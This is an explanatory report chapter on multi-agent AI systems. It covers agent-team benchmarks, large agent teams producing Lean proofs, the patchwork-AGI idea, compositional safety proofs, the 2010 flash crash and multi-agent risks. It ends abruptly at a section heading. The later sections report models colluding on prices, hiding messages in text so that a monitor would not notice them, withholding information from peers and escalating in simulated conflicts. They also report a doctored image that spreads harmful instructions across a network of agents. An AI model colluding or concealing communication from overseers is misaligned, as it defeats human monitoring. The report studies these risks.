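On average the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied very widely by task. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through the filings and a third looks at operations, and none of them has to wait for the others. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three moves: it looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, had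 another check an inventory that everyone could already see, left the crafting to a third, and used most of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), presents this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not as a universal law. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the validation cases, which came from the software and command-line tasks. Each of those sets had only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

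Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. When the researchers counted failed tasks, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. It is still plausible that independent teams amplify errors more than teams with an orchestrator, since an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

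Holding the budget constant is the right way to test whether division of labour itself helps. Such tests are less informative about the largest teams in use, because people often build those teams to spend far more computing power on a problem than one agent could use in the time available.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that teams of AI agents often gained very little over single agents on popular tests. For the final version of the paper, they annotated more than 1,600 records of teams at work in seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Some come from the design of the system, such as an agent that doesn't follow its specification. Others arise between agents, when one ignores what another has told it or fails to ask for clarification. The rest are failures to check the result. Better models alone may fix some of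 these problems, but a team designed without a check on the final answer will remain unreliable.

Agents do worst when they work together as equals. Two coding models working together performed worse than one alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told groups of agents to maximise their joint revenue in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from the others although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives for sharing improved these models' results, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that had failed through lack of skill.

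According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), models work efficiently with another agent when they can treat it as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, because they have had a lot of practice with tools. They have trouble when the other agent is a long-lived peer with its own goals and nobody is in charge. A company can organize its own agents into hierarchies, but agents on an open network belong to different owners and have to work together as peers.

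### Large teams in mathematics and software

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a team of dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the agents' task was to translate the argument into Lean. Their proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which part to finish soon.

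The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with two designers from DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's main idea as a unified tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could break a statement into smaller ones, and any other could ask which pieces were ready to prove. The agents used the same kind of model throughout, but ordinary software now kept the lasting record of the work that the model could not keep itself. GPT-5 scored zero for this ability in Hendrycks and colleagues' test of general intelligence.

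Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a human director, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. A lead agent and 999 helpers, all running the same model, received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The lead divided up the work, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished. They took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team and produced a proof a seventh as long.

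The larger team should not get credit for all of this improvement, because the model was also newer and had a head start from the 47 lemmas. The experiment did not test a single agent with the same budget, so it does not measure how much the other 999 agents improved the quality of the result. They certainly added speed, since one agent producing 100 tokens a second would need more than seven months to write two billion tokens, a third of the first team's six billion.

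Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a larger project with more human involvement. The theorem classifies all finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published with the proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The agents did more than transcribe, since the work turned up 34 notable places where the published arguments needed correction or a different route.

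Both theorems suit teams of agents unusually well. A proof breaks into statements that agents can work on separately, Lean checks each one, and an agent can use a proved lemma without knowing how another agent proved it. Software is harder to divide because its parts affect one another more. Cursor found that when agents had to lock a shared file before changing it, 20 agents produced only as much as two or three. Without a hierarchy, agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

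Cursor later redesigned its system and tested the old and new versions on the same job, with the same models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or the tests. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system saved 68,000 changes in two hours and produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents, and Cursor's staff had to pause it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests. Because the model was the same, the improvement came from better coordination. Cursor was testing its own product, but the difference is much too large to come from a favourable choice of tests.

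The same experiment tested whether every model in a team has to be expensive. The cheapest arrangement, in which Claude Opus 4.8 planned the work and a cheaper coding model, Composer 2.5, carried it out, cost $1,339. Using GPT-5.5 for both jobs cost $10,565. Both arrangements eventually passed every test. In the cheaper one, Opus produced a small fraction of the text but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost. Much cheaper models could follow the detailed instructions a strong model wrote after making the difficult decisions.

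The best number of agents depends on the task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams of agents built web applications, the number of tokens each agent used was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams as coordination took more of the effort. Anthropic's thousand helpers could all be useful because the proof had enough separate pieces for them. A single agent is still best for much everyday work, and Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that companies often use teams where one agent would do better.

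### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents none of which is generally intelligent alone. A firm can do things that no single employee could, and a financial market can combine scattered information into a price that no single trader could have calculated. Similarly, agents with different skills, tools and data could pass tasks among themselves until the network covered everything that people can routinely do. Drexler's AI services are an earlier version of the idea, but Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with what happens if nobody designs the whole network.

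Their economic argument is that the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best model becomes cheaper, a specialised one may still cost slightly less. Demand therefore creates many specialised agents, each adapted to some need, and then routers and marketplaces to connect them. Every new connection makes the network a little more capable, although no buyer is trying to build an AGI. Cursor's bills and Microsoft's prices for its specialised models support the first part of this argument.

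How fast this happens depends on how hard agents are to install and connect. New general technologies such as electricity at first lowered measured productivity, because firms had to reorganise before they benefited. The network will stay sparse if each agent takes months to integrate, but if the standards make connection very easy, it could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. Tomašev and colleagues also think a sudden change is possible, because the network might already contain the skills before a better orchestrator arrives that can combine them.

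Cheap connections explain why a network of agents would grow, but not why it would become general. A market supplies the combinations of skills that people pay for. People pay for most of what other people can do, so there might be few gaps, but someone or something still has to handle a task that no agent has seen before. In the financial example, Agent A does this. Tomašev and colleagues allow for a network with no central orchestrator, in which agents borrow or buy skills directly from one another, but the experiments with peers suggest that today's models would do this badly.

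The network might also include people. Agents could hire a technician to run a laboratory test or a lawyer to read one clause of a contract. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that including people could make the idea trivial, since any group with enough capable people is already generally intelligent. They still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinate everything while people do only narrow or physical jobs. This distinction is sensible, but people in the network may find it hard to tell who is directing the work, since a technician who receives an ordinary order might never learn that no person placed it.

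A developer's tests would probably detect an AGI built as one model, but a patchwork AGI might never have a clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues propose signs to watch for. The main one is that networks of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also map which agents exchange work and look for stable, closely connected clusters that act as a core.

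The main sign, that no member could do the task alone, would be hard to confirm because someone would have to test every member, including agents whose owners have no reason to cooperate. Even Anthropic, which controlled all of its 1,000 agents, did not report such a test. There is also no agreed number of subjects a network must cover to count as general. Mapping the exchanges may be easier, at least for whoever runs the marketplace.

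### Copies, specialists and single minds

The successful teams are weak evidence that specialists can combine into a general intelligence, because few of their members are specialists. All 1,000 agents in the second Fermat team ran the same general-purpose model, as did all five doctors on Microsoft's diagnostic panel. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work against each other. Teams of copies show that coordination can extend a general model's working time, memory and reliability, but they do not show that narrow models can make up for one another's missing abilities.

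A proper test would connect models that can each work in only one field through a fixed program, and give the group a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. None of these experiments comes close to that. Where specialised models do contribute, as in OpenAI's protein designs or Cursor's cheap coding agents, a general model usually does the planning. Developers are still building general models, so orchestrators are plentiful. If developers stopped, the resulting networks would lack good orchestrators, and patchwork AGI would become much less likely.

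However, the hypothesis only needs members that fall short of AGI, and these can include general-purpose models with poor long-term memory and uneven skills. The evidence is better for such models. Shared records made up for the memory that Claude's first Fermat teams lacked, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams helped most at a task where single agents usually failed. But the threshold in those experiments also gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis. As single models improve, there are more tasks at which a team no longer helps, so one model might become an AGI before any network does.

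One could also reply that a network able to do everything people can do is an AGI, and that calling it a patchwork changes only the name. This is largely right for a team like Anthropic's. It had one operator, one lead, one database and one task, and the operator could test it, alter it or switch it off as a unit, so it makes no important difference whether its computation happens in one model or in a thousand copies.

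Such a team still differs from a single mind in some ways. Its members have to put what they know into messages, which people can read more easily than a model's internal calculations. Limiting how much the agents can send could make them focus on what matters, but outsiders may not be able to understand very compressed messages. Messages also lose information. A single agent can draw on its whole history, while a team member has only what the others chose to pass on. People can change a team's rules, as Cursor did between its two versions, more easily than they can change a trained network. A team can also survive the loss of any one member, which helps when an agent crashes but can make the team harder to stop.

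The reply fails for a network that forms from agents belonging to many owners. No one could have tested the network before it existed, because no one assembled it. Each owner can switch off only their own agents, and the remaining agents may find replacements through the same protocols they used to find the originals. The network's abilities might equal those of a single AGI, but it would have no developer to hold responsible and no single set of goals to inspect.

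## Why safe components can form an unsafe system

Bleach and ammonia are common in cleaning products and are safe when people use them separately and follow the label. When mixed, they produce chloramine, a toxic gas that can cause chest pain and shortness of breath. The Georgia Department of Public Health's *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations* warns about four such pairs, two of which include vinegar. A laboratory that tested each product separately would not detect the gas, because none of the products contains it.

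Compositional risk is danger that comes from a combination of components and not from any one of them alone. It matters for the premise that specialised tools stay harmless when developers connect them, because testing each tool thoroughly does not show that the connected system is safe.

### A proof with three capabilities

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proved formally that safe components can form an unsafe AI system. In this proof, a capability is anything a system can do, such as recognising speech or querying a database, whether a model, an ordinary program or a person does it. A rule lists some capabilities as inputs and others as results, and it applies only when all its inputs are present. A rule with two or more inputs expresses a joint dependency.

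The closure of a set of capabilities is everything reachable from it. To calculate the closure, a program applies every rule whose inputs are present, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera illustrates the procedure with a travel-booking system that has 12 capabilities and eight rules. The system starts with only two capabilities, interpreting a customer's request and retrieving the customer's profile. Interpreting the request is enough to allow searches for flights, hotels and visa requirements. The profile and the flight and hotel searches together allow the system to find the best price. After five rounds it has all 12 capabilities, including the ability to offer a discounted package of flight, hotel and insurance.

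A starting set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of the capabilities someone has chosen to forbid. For example, a system might have just three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | u₁ | Yes, because the rule also needs u₂ |
| u₂ | u₂ | Yes, because the rule also needs u₁ |
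| u₁ and u₂ | u₁, u₂ and f | No |

This is enough to prove that two safe sets can become unsafe when someone combines them. Neither component has to be general or intelligent, or have a goal, although a person or an orchestrator still has to bring the two together. The danger would be harder to detect with a rule that has three inputs, because every component on its own and every pair would pass a test.

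### Why pairwise links miss the danger

Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph, in which an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. In such a graph, safety carries over from parts to wholes. Every path starts from a single capability and needs no others along the way, so if two sets of capabilities can reach something together, one of them can reach it alone. This gives cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), where A ∪ B combines the two sets and cl(A), the closure of A, is A plus everything reachable from it. If neither A nor B can reach a dangerous capability f, the two together can't reach it either.

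The graph cannot show that f needs both u₁ and u₂. An arrow from u₁ to f would wrongly mark u₁ as dangerous by itself, and an arrow from u₂ would do the same for u₂. With no arrows to f, the graph makes f look unreachable. An engineer could add a node that means "u₁ and u₂ together", but only after noticing that the pair matters, and the new node would be the joint rule in another form. A diagram can therefore correctly show what each tool can lead to by itself and still leave out a dangerous combination.

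### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is a combination that reaches something forbidden but would become safe if it lost any one of its members. The pair u₁ and u₂ is an example. Every unsafe combination contains at least one minimal unsafe set, because someone could keep removing members until removing any other would make the rest safe.

This leads to a test for a coalition, Spera's term for a group of agents that share their capabilities. The coalition is unsafe if the agents' combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, and safe otherwise.

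Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies this to customer service at an imaginary telephone company. The system has 12 capabilities, and one of the forbidden ones is exporting account data in bulk. By one of the rules, an agent that can read both bills and payment details can also make the export. By others, an agent that can classify customers' requests gains access to bills, and if it can also look up customers, it gains access to payment details. Apart from the export capability itself, three minimal unsafe sets lead to the export:

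- reading bills and reading payment details
- classifying requests and reading payment details
- classifying requests and looking up customers

Spera missed the last pair. The paper describes a billing agent as safe on its own, but the agent can both classify requests and look up customers, so by the paper's own rules it can reach the forbidden export without any help. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but it shows how easily a person can overlook a dangerous combination among only 12 capabilities, and why it is better to have a computer calculate the closure.

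For one known coalition, that calculation is fast, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of capabilities and the total length of the rules. Checking whether a particular set is a minimal unsafe set is also fast. The computer calculates the closure of the whole set, then of the set with each member left out in turn, which makes 11 calculations for a set of ten.

Spera nevertheless classifies this check as coNP-complete, which would mean nobody knows a fast method for it. That must be a mistake, unless every problem in that class has a fast method, which would settle the P versus NP question. Another of the paper's theorems, that each added capability brings diminishing returns, fails on the three-capability example. Adding u₂ to an empty set gains only u₂, but adding it to a set that contains u₁ gains both u₂ and f.

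The hard part is listing every minimal unsafe set, because there can be an enormous number of them. Suppose a forbidden result requires ten jobs, and each job has its own two interchangeable tools. Any choice of one tool per job is a minimal unsafe set, so the 20 tools form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such sets. With 50 jobs and 100 tools, there are more than a quadrillion. A company that runs one fixed team of agents doesn't need the list, since it can calculate the team's closure. A marketplace where new teams form all the time would have more use for the list, but it could calculate each team's closure instead.

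### How many combinations there are to test

If nobody knows the rules, testers have to put components together and see what happens. The number of possible combinations rises very quickly. The following figures are for 20 components.

| Components in the combination | Number of combinations | Time needed at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | About 3 hours |
| 3 | 1,140 | 19 hours |
| 4 | 4,845 | Over 3 days |
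| 5 | 15,504 | Almost 11 days |
| 6 | 38,760 | About 27 days |
| Any number from 2 to 20 | 1,048,555 | About 2 years |

Twenty components form 190 pairs, because each can go with 19 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. There are far more combinations of two or more components, because every component can be either in or out. That gives 2²⁰ possibilities, minus the empty set and the 20 single components. Each additional component roughly doubles the number of combinations. With 40 components there are only 780 pairs but more than a trillion combinations.

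Testers may not need to try every selection of components. In Spera's model, adding a capability never takes another one away, so if all 20 components together can't reach anything forbidden, no smaller selection can either. One test of the complete system would then replace a million. But a system with many components may well fail that test, and its developers would want to know which smaller selections they can still use. Real systems also break the model's assumption. If one component checks the others' work, a system without it can be more dangerous than the complete one.

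Experience with ordinary software gives some reason for optimism. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures from 1999 to 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most involved only one or two conditions, and progressively fewer involved three or more. A two-condition fault might appear only when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that nobody has found a failure involving more than six factors. Covering every combination of up to six would therefore be almost as good as testing everything. For 20 components, that means about 60,000 combinations instead of a million, and far fewer tests, since one test can cover many combinations.

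It is unclear whether this holds for AI agents. NIST's factors are mostly settings and inputs with values that a tester can list, whereas an agent's input can be any text. An agent can also behave differently in two runs that start from exactly the same situation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that testers therefore have to repeat each test many times. They also note that failures between agents often take time to develop and spread, so a test with a single question and answer will usually miss them.

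### Joint dependencies in ordinary tasks

Joint dependencies also occur outside proofs. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 records of tasks that required several tools, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The share was 47.4% in the 500 records from ToolBench and 36.5% in the 400 from TaskBench, both public collections.

The figure measures the structure of these ordinary tasks, not how often they caused harm. A joint dependency is usually harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel booking before the system can produce an itinerary. Spera acknowledges that the results do not show that any safety incident occurred. Estimating the danger would also require knowing how many joint dependencies lead to a forbidden result, which the study did not measure.

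Even as a measure of structure, the figure is provisional. A program inferred the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of those records by hand and mostly agreed. TaskBench came with its own labels. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more collections but had no results when the paper appeared. Both collections counted so far consist of tasks that need several tools, so joint dependencies are probably less common in everyday use of AI, where many requests need one tool or none.

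Spera also tested a conventional workflow planner on joint dependencies when some branches of a task finished later than others. In 38.2% of cases, the planner started a step before all of its inputs were ready. Most such errors would only make the task fail, but they show that planners in working software can mishandle joint dependencies.

Joint dependencies are much of the reason for connecting tools, so developers can't simply ban them. Spera's customer-service paper uses the same calculation to look for both forbidden results and new services that a company could sell. It projects that this would be worth a net $20.7 million a year to a telephone company, but the figure isn't based on measurements from a working system.

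### How far the theorem reaches

The underlying mathematics is old, as Spera acknowledges. Logicians have long studied rules of the form "if all of these are true, then so is that", and computer scientists have found the same kind of failure in models of processes that share resources. Security specialists have known for decades that an attacker can combine permissions that seem harmless separately. Spera's contribution was to apply the idea to AI agents. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) later showed that the framework is equivalent to a simple part of Datalog, a language for querying databases, so engineers can use existing methods to update the closure when a rule changes, without recomputing it from scratch.

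The theorem shows that safe components don't guarantee a safe system, but not how likely a combination is to be dangerous. It applies equally to a system with one dangerous combination in a million and to one where half the combinations are dangerous. It also covers only what a system could do, not what it is likely to do. An agent able to export a company's account data may never do so, and how likely it is to try depends on its instructions, its training and the people using it.

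Better component design can sometimes fix the problem, although Spera claims it cannot. If the telephone company's database refused all bulk requests, no combination of agents could make the export. Testers can also attach conditions to a component's certification, like the Georgia poster's warning to "NEVER mix bleach with anything but plain water". Engineers formalise such conditions as contracts, in which each part's guarantee has to satisfy the next part's assumption. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sketches a version for single AI agents but leaves groups of agents as an open problem. The theorem shows only that unconditional tests of the parts cannot establish that the whole is safe.

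Spera's method assumes that someone has a complete list of rules for what happens when components are combined, as chemists do for cleaning products. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose language model, whose developers keep discovering new things it can do. If a rule is missing, the calculation can certify a dangerous system as safe. Specialised tools have an advantage here because it is much easier to list everything that a program with fixed inputs and outputs can do.

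The method also assumes that a capability, once gained, lasts forever. In practice, a password may expire after a minute, or an agent may use up its budget. The closure can then include results the system could never reach, because the necessary inputs are never available at the same time. This errs on the side of caution, but too many false alarms could lead a company to ignore the method's warnings.

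Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. Anyone can check the three-capability proof, so this commercial interest doesn't affect it. But the interest is a reason to be careful with the broader claims about the method's practical usefulness, especially since two of the paper's other theorems are wrong.

### Testing the system in its setting

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) showed experimentally that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself.

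The other component in a harmful combination need not be an AI system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) argues that most questions about a model's safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use it. One of its examples is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email's text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write such emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary ones.

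They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It makes sense to train the model itself to refuse to produce these.

The argument from missing context is weaker for an agent that carries out a whole job, since it would have both the email and the web page in its context. Specialised tools usually have less context than a general agent, so they are less able to recognise a harmful purpose. Replacing general agents with narrow tools would therefore make some misuse harder for the AI itself to detect, even if each tool could do less.

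On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, safety testers should find out what attackers can now achieve with the best models and other available software, so that defenders have time to prepare. They think it pointless to ask whether anyone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Testers should also measure marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what people can already do without it. Independent testers should lead this work, they argue, because a developer has little incentive to build the most effective attack it can. If the attack worked, the developer might be unable to prevent it by changing the model, and would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something useful to attackers.

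A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to blanket claims on either side, because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, which grew out of a meeting of more than 45 specialists. They describe growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of systems as of models.

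Minimal unsafe sets help show when a safeguard inside one model is enough. If the same component belongs to every minimal unsafe set, removing it makes all the remaining combinations safe. A model with a rare and dangerous skill may be such a component, in which case its developer can greatly reduce the risk by restricting that model alone. If many other components could take its place, restricting it achieves little.

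Engineers in other fields already test systems in the settings where they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which engineers assess for particular road layouts and speed limits. By contrast, researchers studying the most advanced AI models typically look at dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

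Reid and colleagues likewise recommend testing the complete system, with all its agents connected as they will be in use. This is difficult because testers have to decide what counts as part of the system, and its agents and the links between them may change after the test. Agents also adapt to one another, so their behaviour during the test may not last. Existing tests mostly use simplified simulations, and Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between what those simulations cover and what happens in real use.

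These difficulties already influence what companies deploy. Before approving a new system, a company's risk assessors normally expect a full list of what it will do, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose agent. According to Reid and colleagues, many agent projects never get past the experimental stage for this reason. Companies usually get approval by restricting the agent to a small set of actions, which limits it to narrower, more routine tasks. So even if general agents cost no more, companies would have a reason to choose narrow systems, whose actions an assessor can list.

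## Harm from many systems interacting

Pricing programs at rival petrol stations respond to one another's prices, and trading programs at different firms respond to one another's orders. Nobody tests these programs together, because nobody owns them all. Their interactions can therefore cause harm that no user intended and no single system planned, even if each program works as designed.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when competing sellers keep prices high. The paper also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Two, network effects and destabilising dynamics, explain cascades, in which one system's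 error or reaction becomes another's input. The others are private information, selection pressures, difficulty making trustworthy commitments, abilities or goals that emerge only in a group, and weak security.

### Cascades

Hammond and colleagues measured a slow cascade using 100 news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote the article in different styles, such as humorous or aimed at teenagers. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new version. It got about 96% right at first but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A loss of only 6% per rewrite would produce that fall (0.96 × 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.59), and an editor who checked a single rewrite might well have accepted it. Newer models probably lose less each time, but small losses still compound over a long enough chain.

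Errors can also spread from one agent to many. Hammond and colleagues describe another experiment in which one doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, because each affected agent passed the harmful instructions on. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. An attacker planted that image, but an honest mistake could spread the same way if agents trust and repeat what they receive.

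Systems that share a model can fail together without communicating. Suppose ten hospitals each use an unrelated system with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in 10²⁰. If all ten run the same model and the fault is in the model, the chance is one in 100. Separately built specialised models would reduce this danger, but specialised versions of one general model might all inherit its faults.

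### The flash crash of 2010

A cascade doesn't require advanced AI. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. A large investor, which press reports identified as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, then used a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, and was apparently meant to protect the firm against a fall in shares it owned.

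| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The investor's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency trading firms trade over 27,000 contracts, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of leading shares is down almost 1,000 points (about 9%) on the day, including 600 points in five minutes |
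| 3:07 | The Dow has regained most of those 600 points |

The selling program aimed for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in many new buyers. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's sales would rise from 900 to 4,500, even if few people wanted to buy.

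Other programs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Many firms' systems then stopped trading automatically. So few offers remained that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The crash briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value. Prices steadied after the five-second pause, and by 3 p.m. most shares were trading at normal prices again.

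Staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, concluded in their joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) that the automated sale set off the crash in a nervous market already short of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, nevertheless wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the report, that there was "no one culprit". Waddell & Reed denied intending to disrupt the market and said that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the same contract that day, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

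Others disputed the official account. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports that the data firm Nanex found that most of the investor's sales came after prices had reached their lowest point. Nanex attributed the crash more to overloaded price-reporting systems. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with market manipulation, and the CFTC concluded that he was at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance. The crash may therefore have had a partly deliberate cause, although nobody has suggested that one person planned the whole sequence.

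The evidence on amplification is clearer. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites a study which found that, at the peak, 95% of trades were triggered by other trades. If each trade triggers *n* more on average, one outside order leads to 1 + n + n² + …, or 1/(1 − n), trades in total. That is two trades when *n* is 0.5, but 20 when it is 0.95. In the 2017 paper's model, a crash can happen even though every trader assigns it zero probability, if the traders sufficiently underestimate how far their combined orders move the price.

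### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Two drivers who both want to let an ambulance through can still block it if one pulls to the right and the other to the left. Hammond and colleagues reproduced this problem with two versions of GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, which call for moving right, and the other on Indian rules, which they took to require moving left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it.

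Specialisation caused these failures, because each model had learned a rule that works only if everyone else follows it. The experiment used deliberately clashing rules, so its result doesn't predict how often real cars would fail. But companies that tune models separately for their own customers could create similar clashes without noticing.

Agents with different owners often have different goals, so even perfect communication may not produce cooperation. Suppose five companies fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish they leave each month double by the next, up to that limit. Each company can take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month they try to take 60 and empty the lake. In GovSim, a test with 15 language models sharing fish, pasture or clean air, even the most advanced models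 avoided a collapse only 54% of the time. In a separate simulation of eight nations, all five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

Collusion is the opposite problem, and it doesn't require a secret agreement. Two petrol stations might each make €1,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it makes €1,500 a day until its rival responds, after which both make €600 a day. If the rival takes a week to respond, the station gains an extra €3,500 before then. If the rival's program responds within an hour, the gain is only about €21, and the station then loses €400 a day. A program that learns from its own sales can therefore come to avoid price cuts without exchanging any messages with its competitor.

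German petrol stations began to adopt pricing programs widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. This strongly suggests collusion, though better forecasts of demand might explain part of the rise. The harm to any one driver was small, but drivers had no obvious way to detect it.

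Language models can also collude through hidden messages. In one experiment, a model had to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable monitor would not notice it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%, although nobody had trained them to do so. *Colosseum* (2026) proposes a way to audit groups of cooperating agents for collusion.

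Most of these experiments used models that are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its owner's interests in ways that harm other people. OpenAI's o3 cooperated less well than the weaker o3-mini, even when helping had no downside for the model, which also suggests that greater ability won't solve these problems by itself.

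Testing models one at a time is unlikely to show how they will behave in a group. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four safety tests covering misuse, hijacking by hidden instructions and misaligned goals. They found no evidence that the models ranked consistently across the tests, with agreement of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. If an agent's score on one safety test is such a poor guide to its score on another, it is a weak basis for predicting how agents with different owners will interact.

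### The strike on a school in Minab

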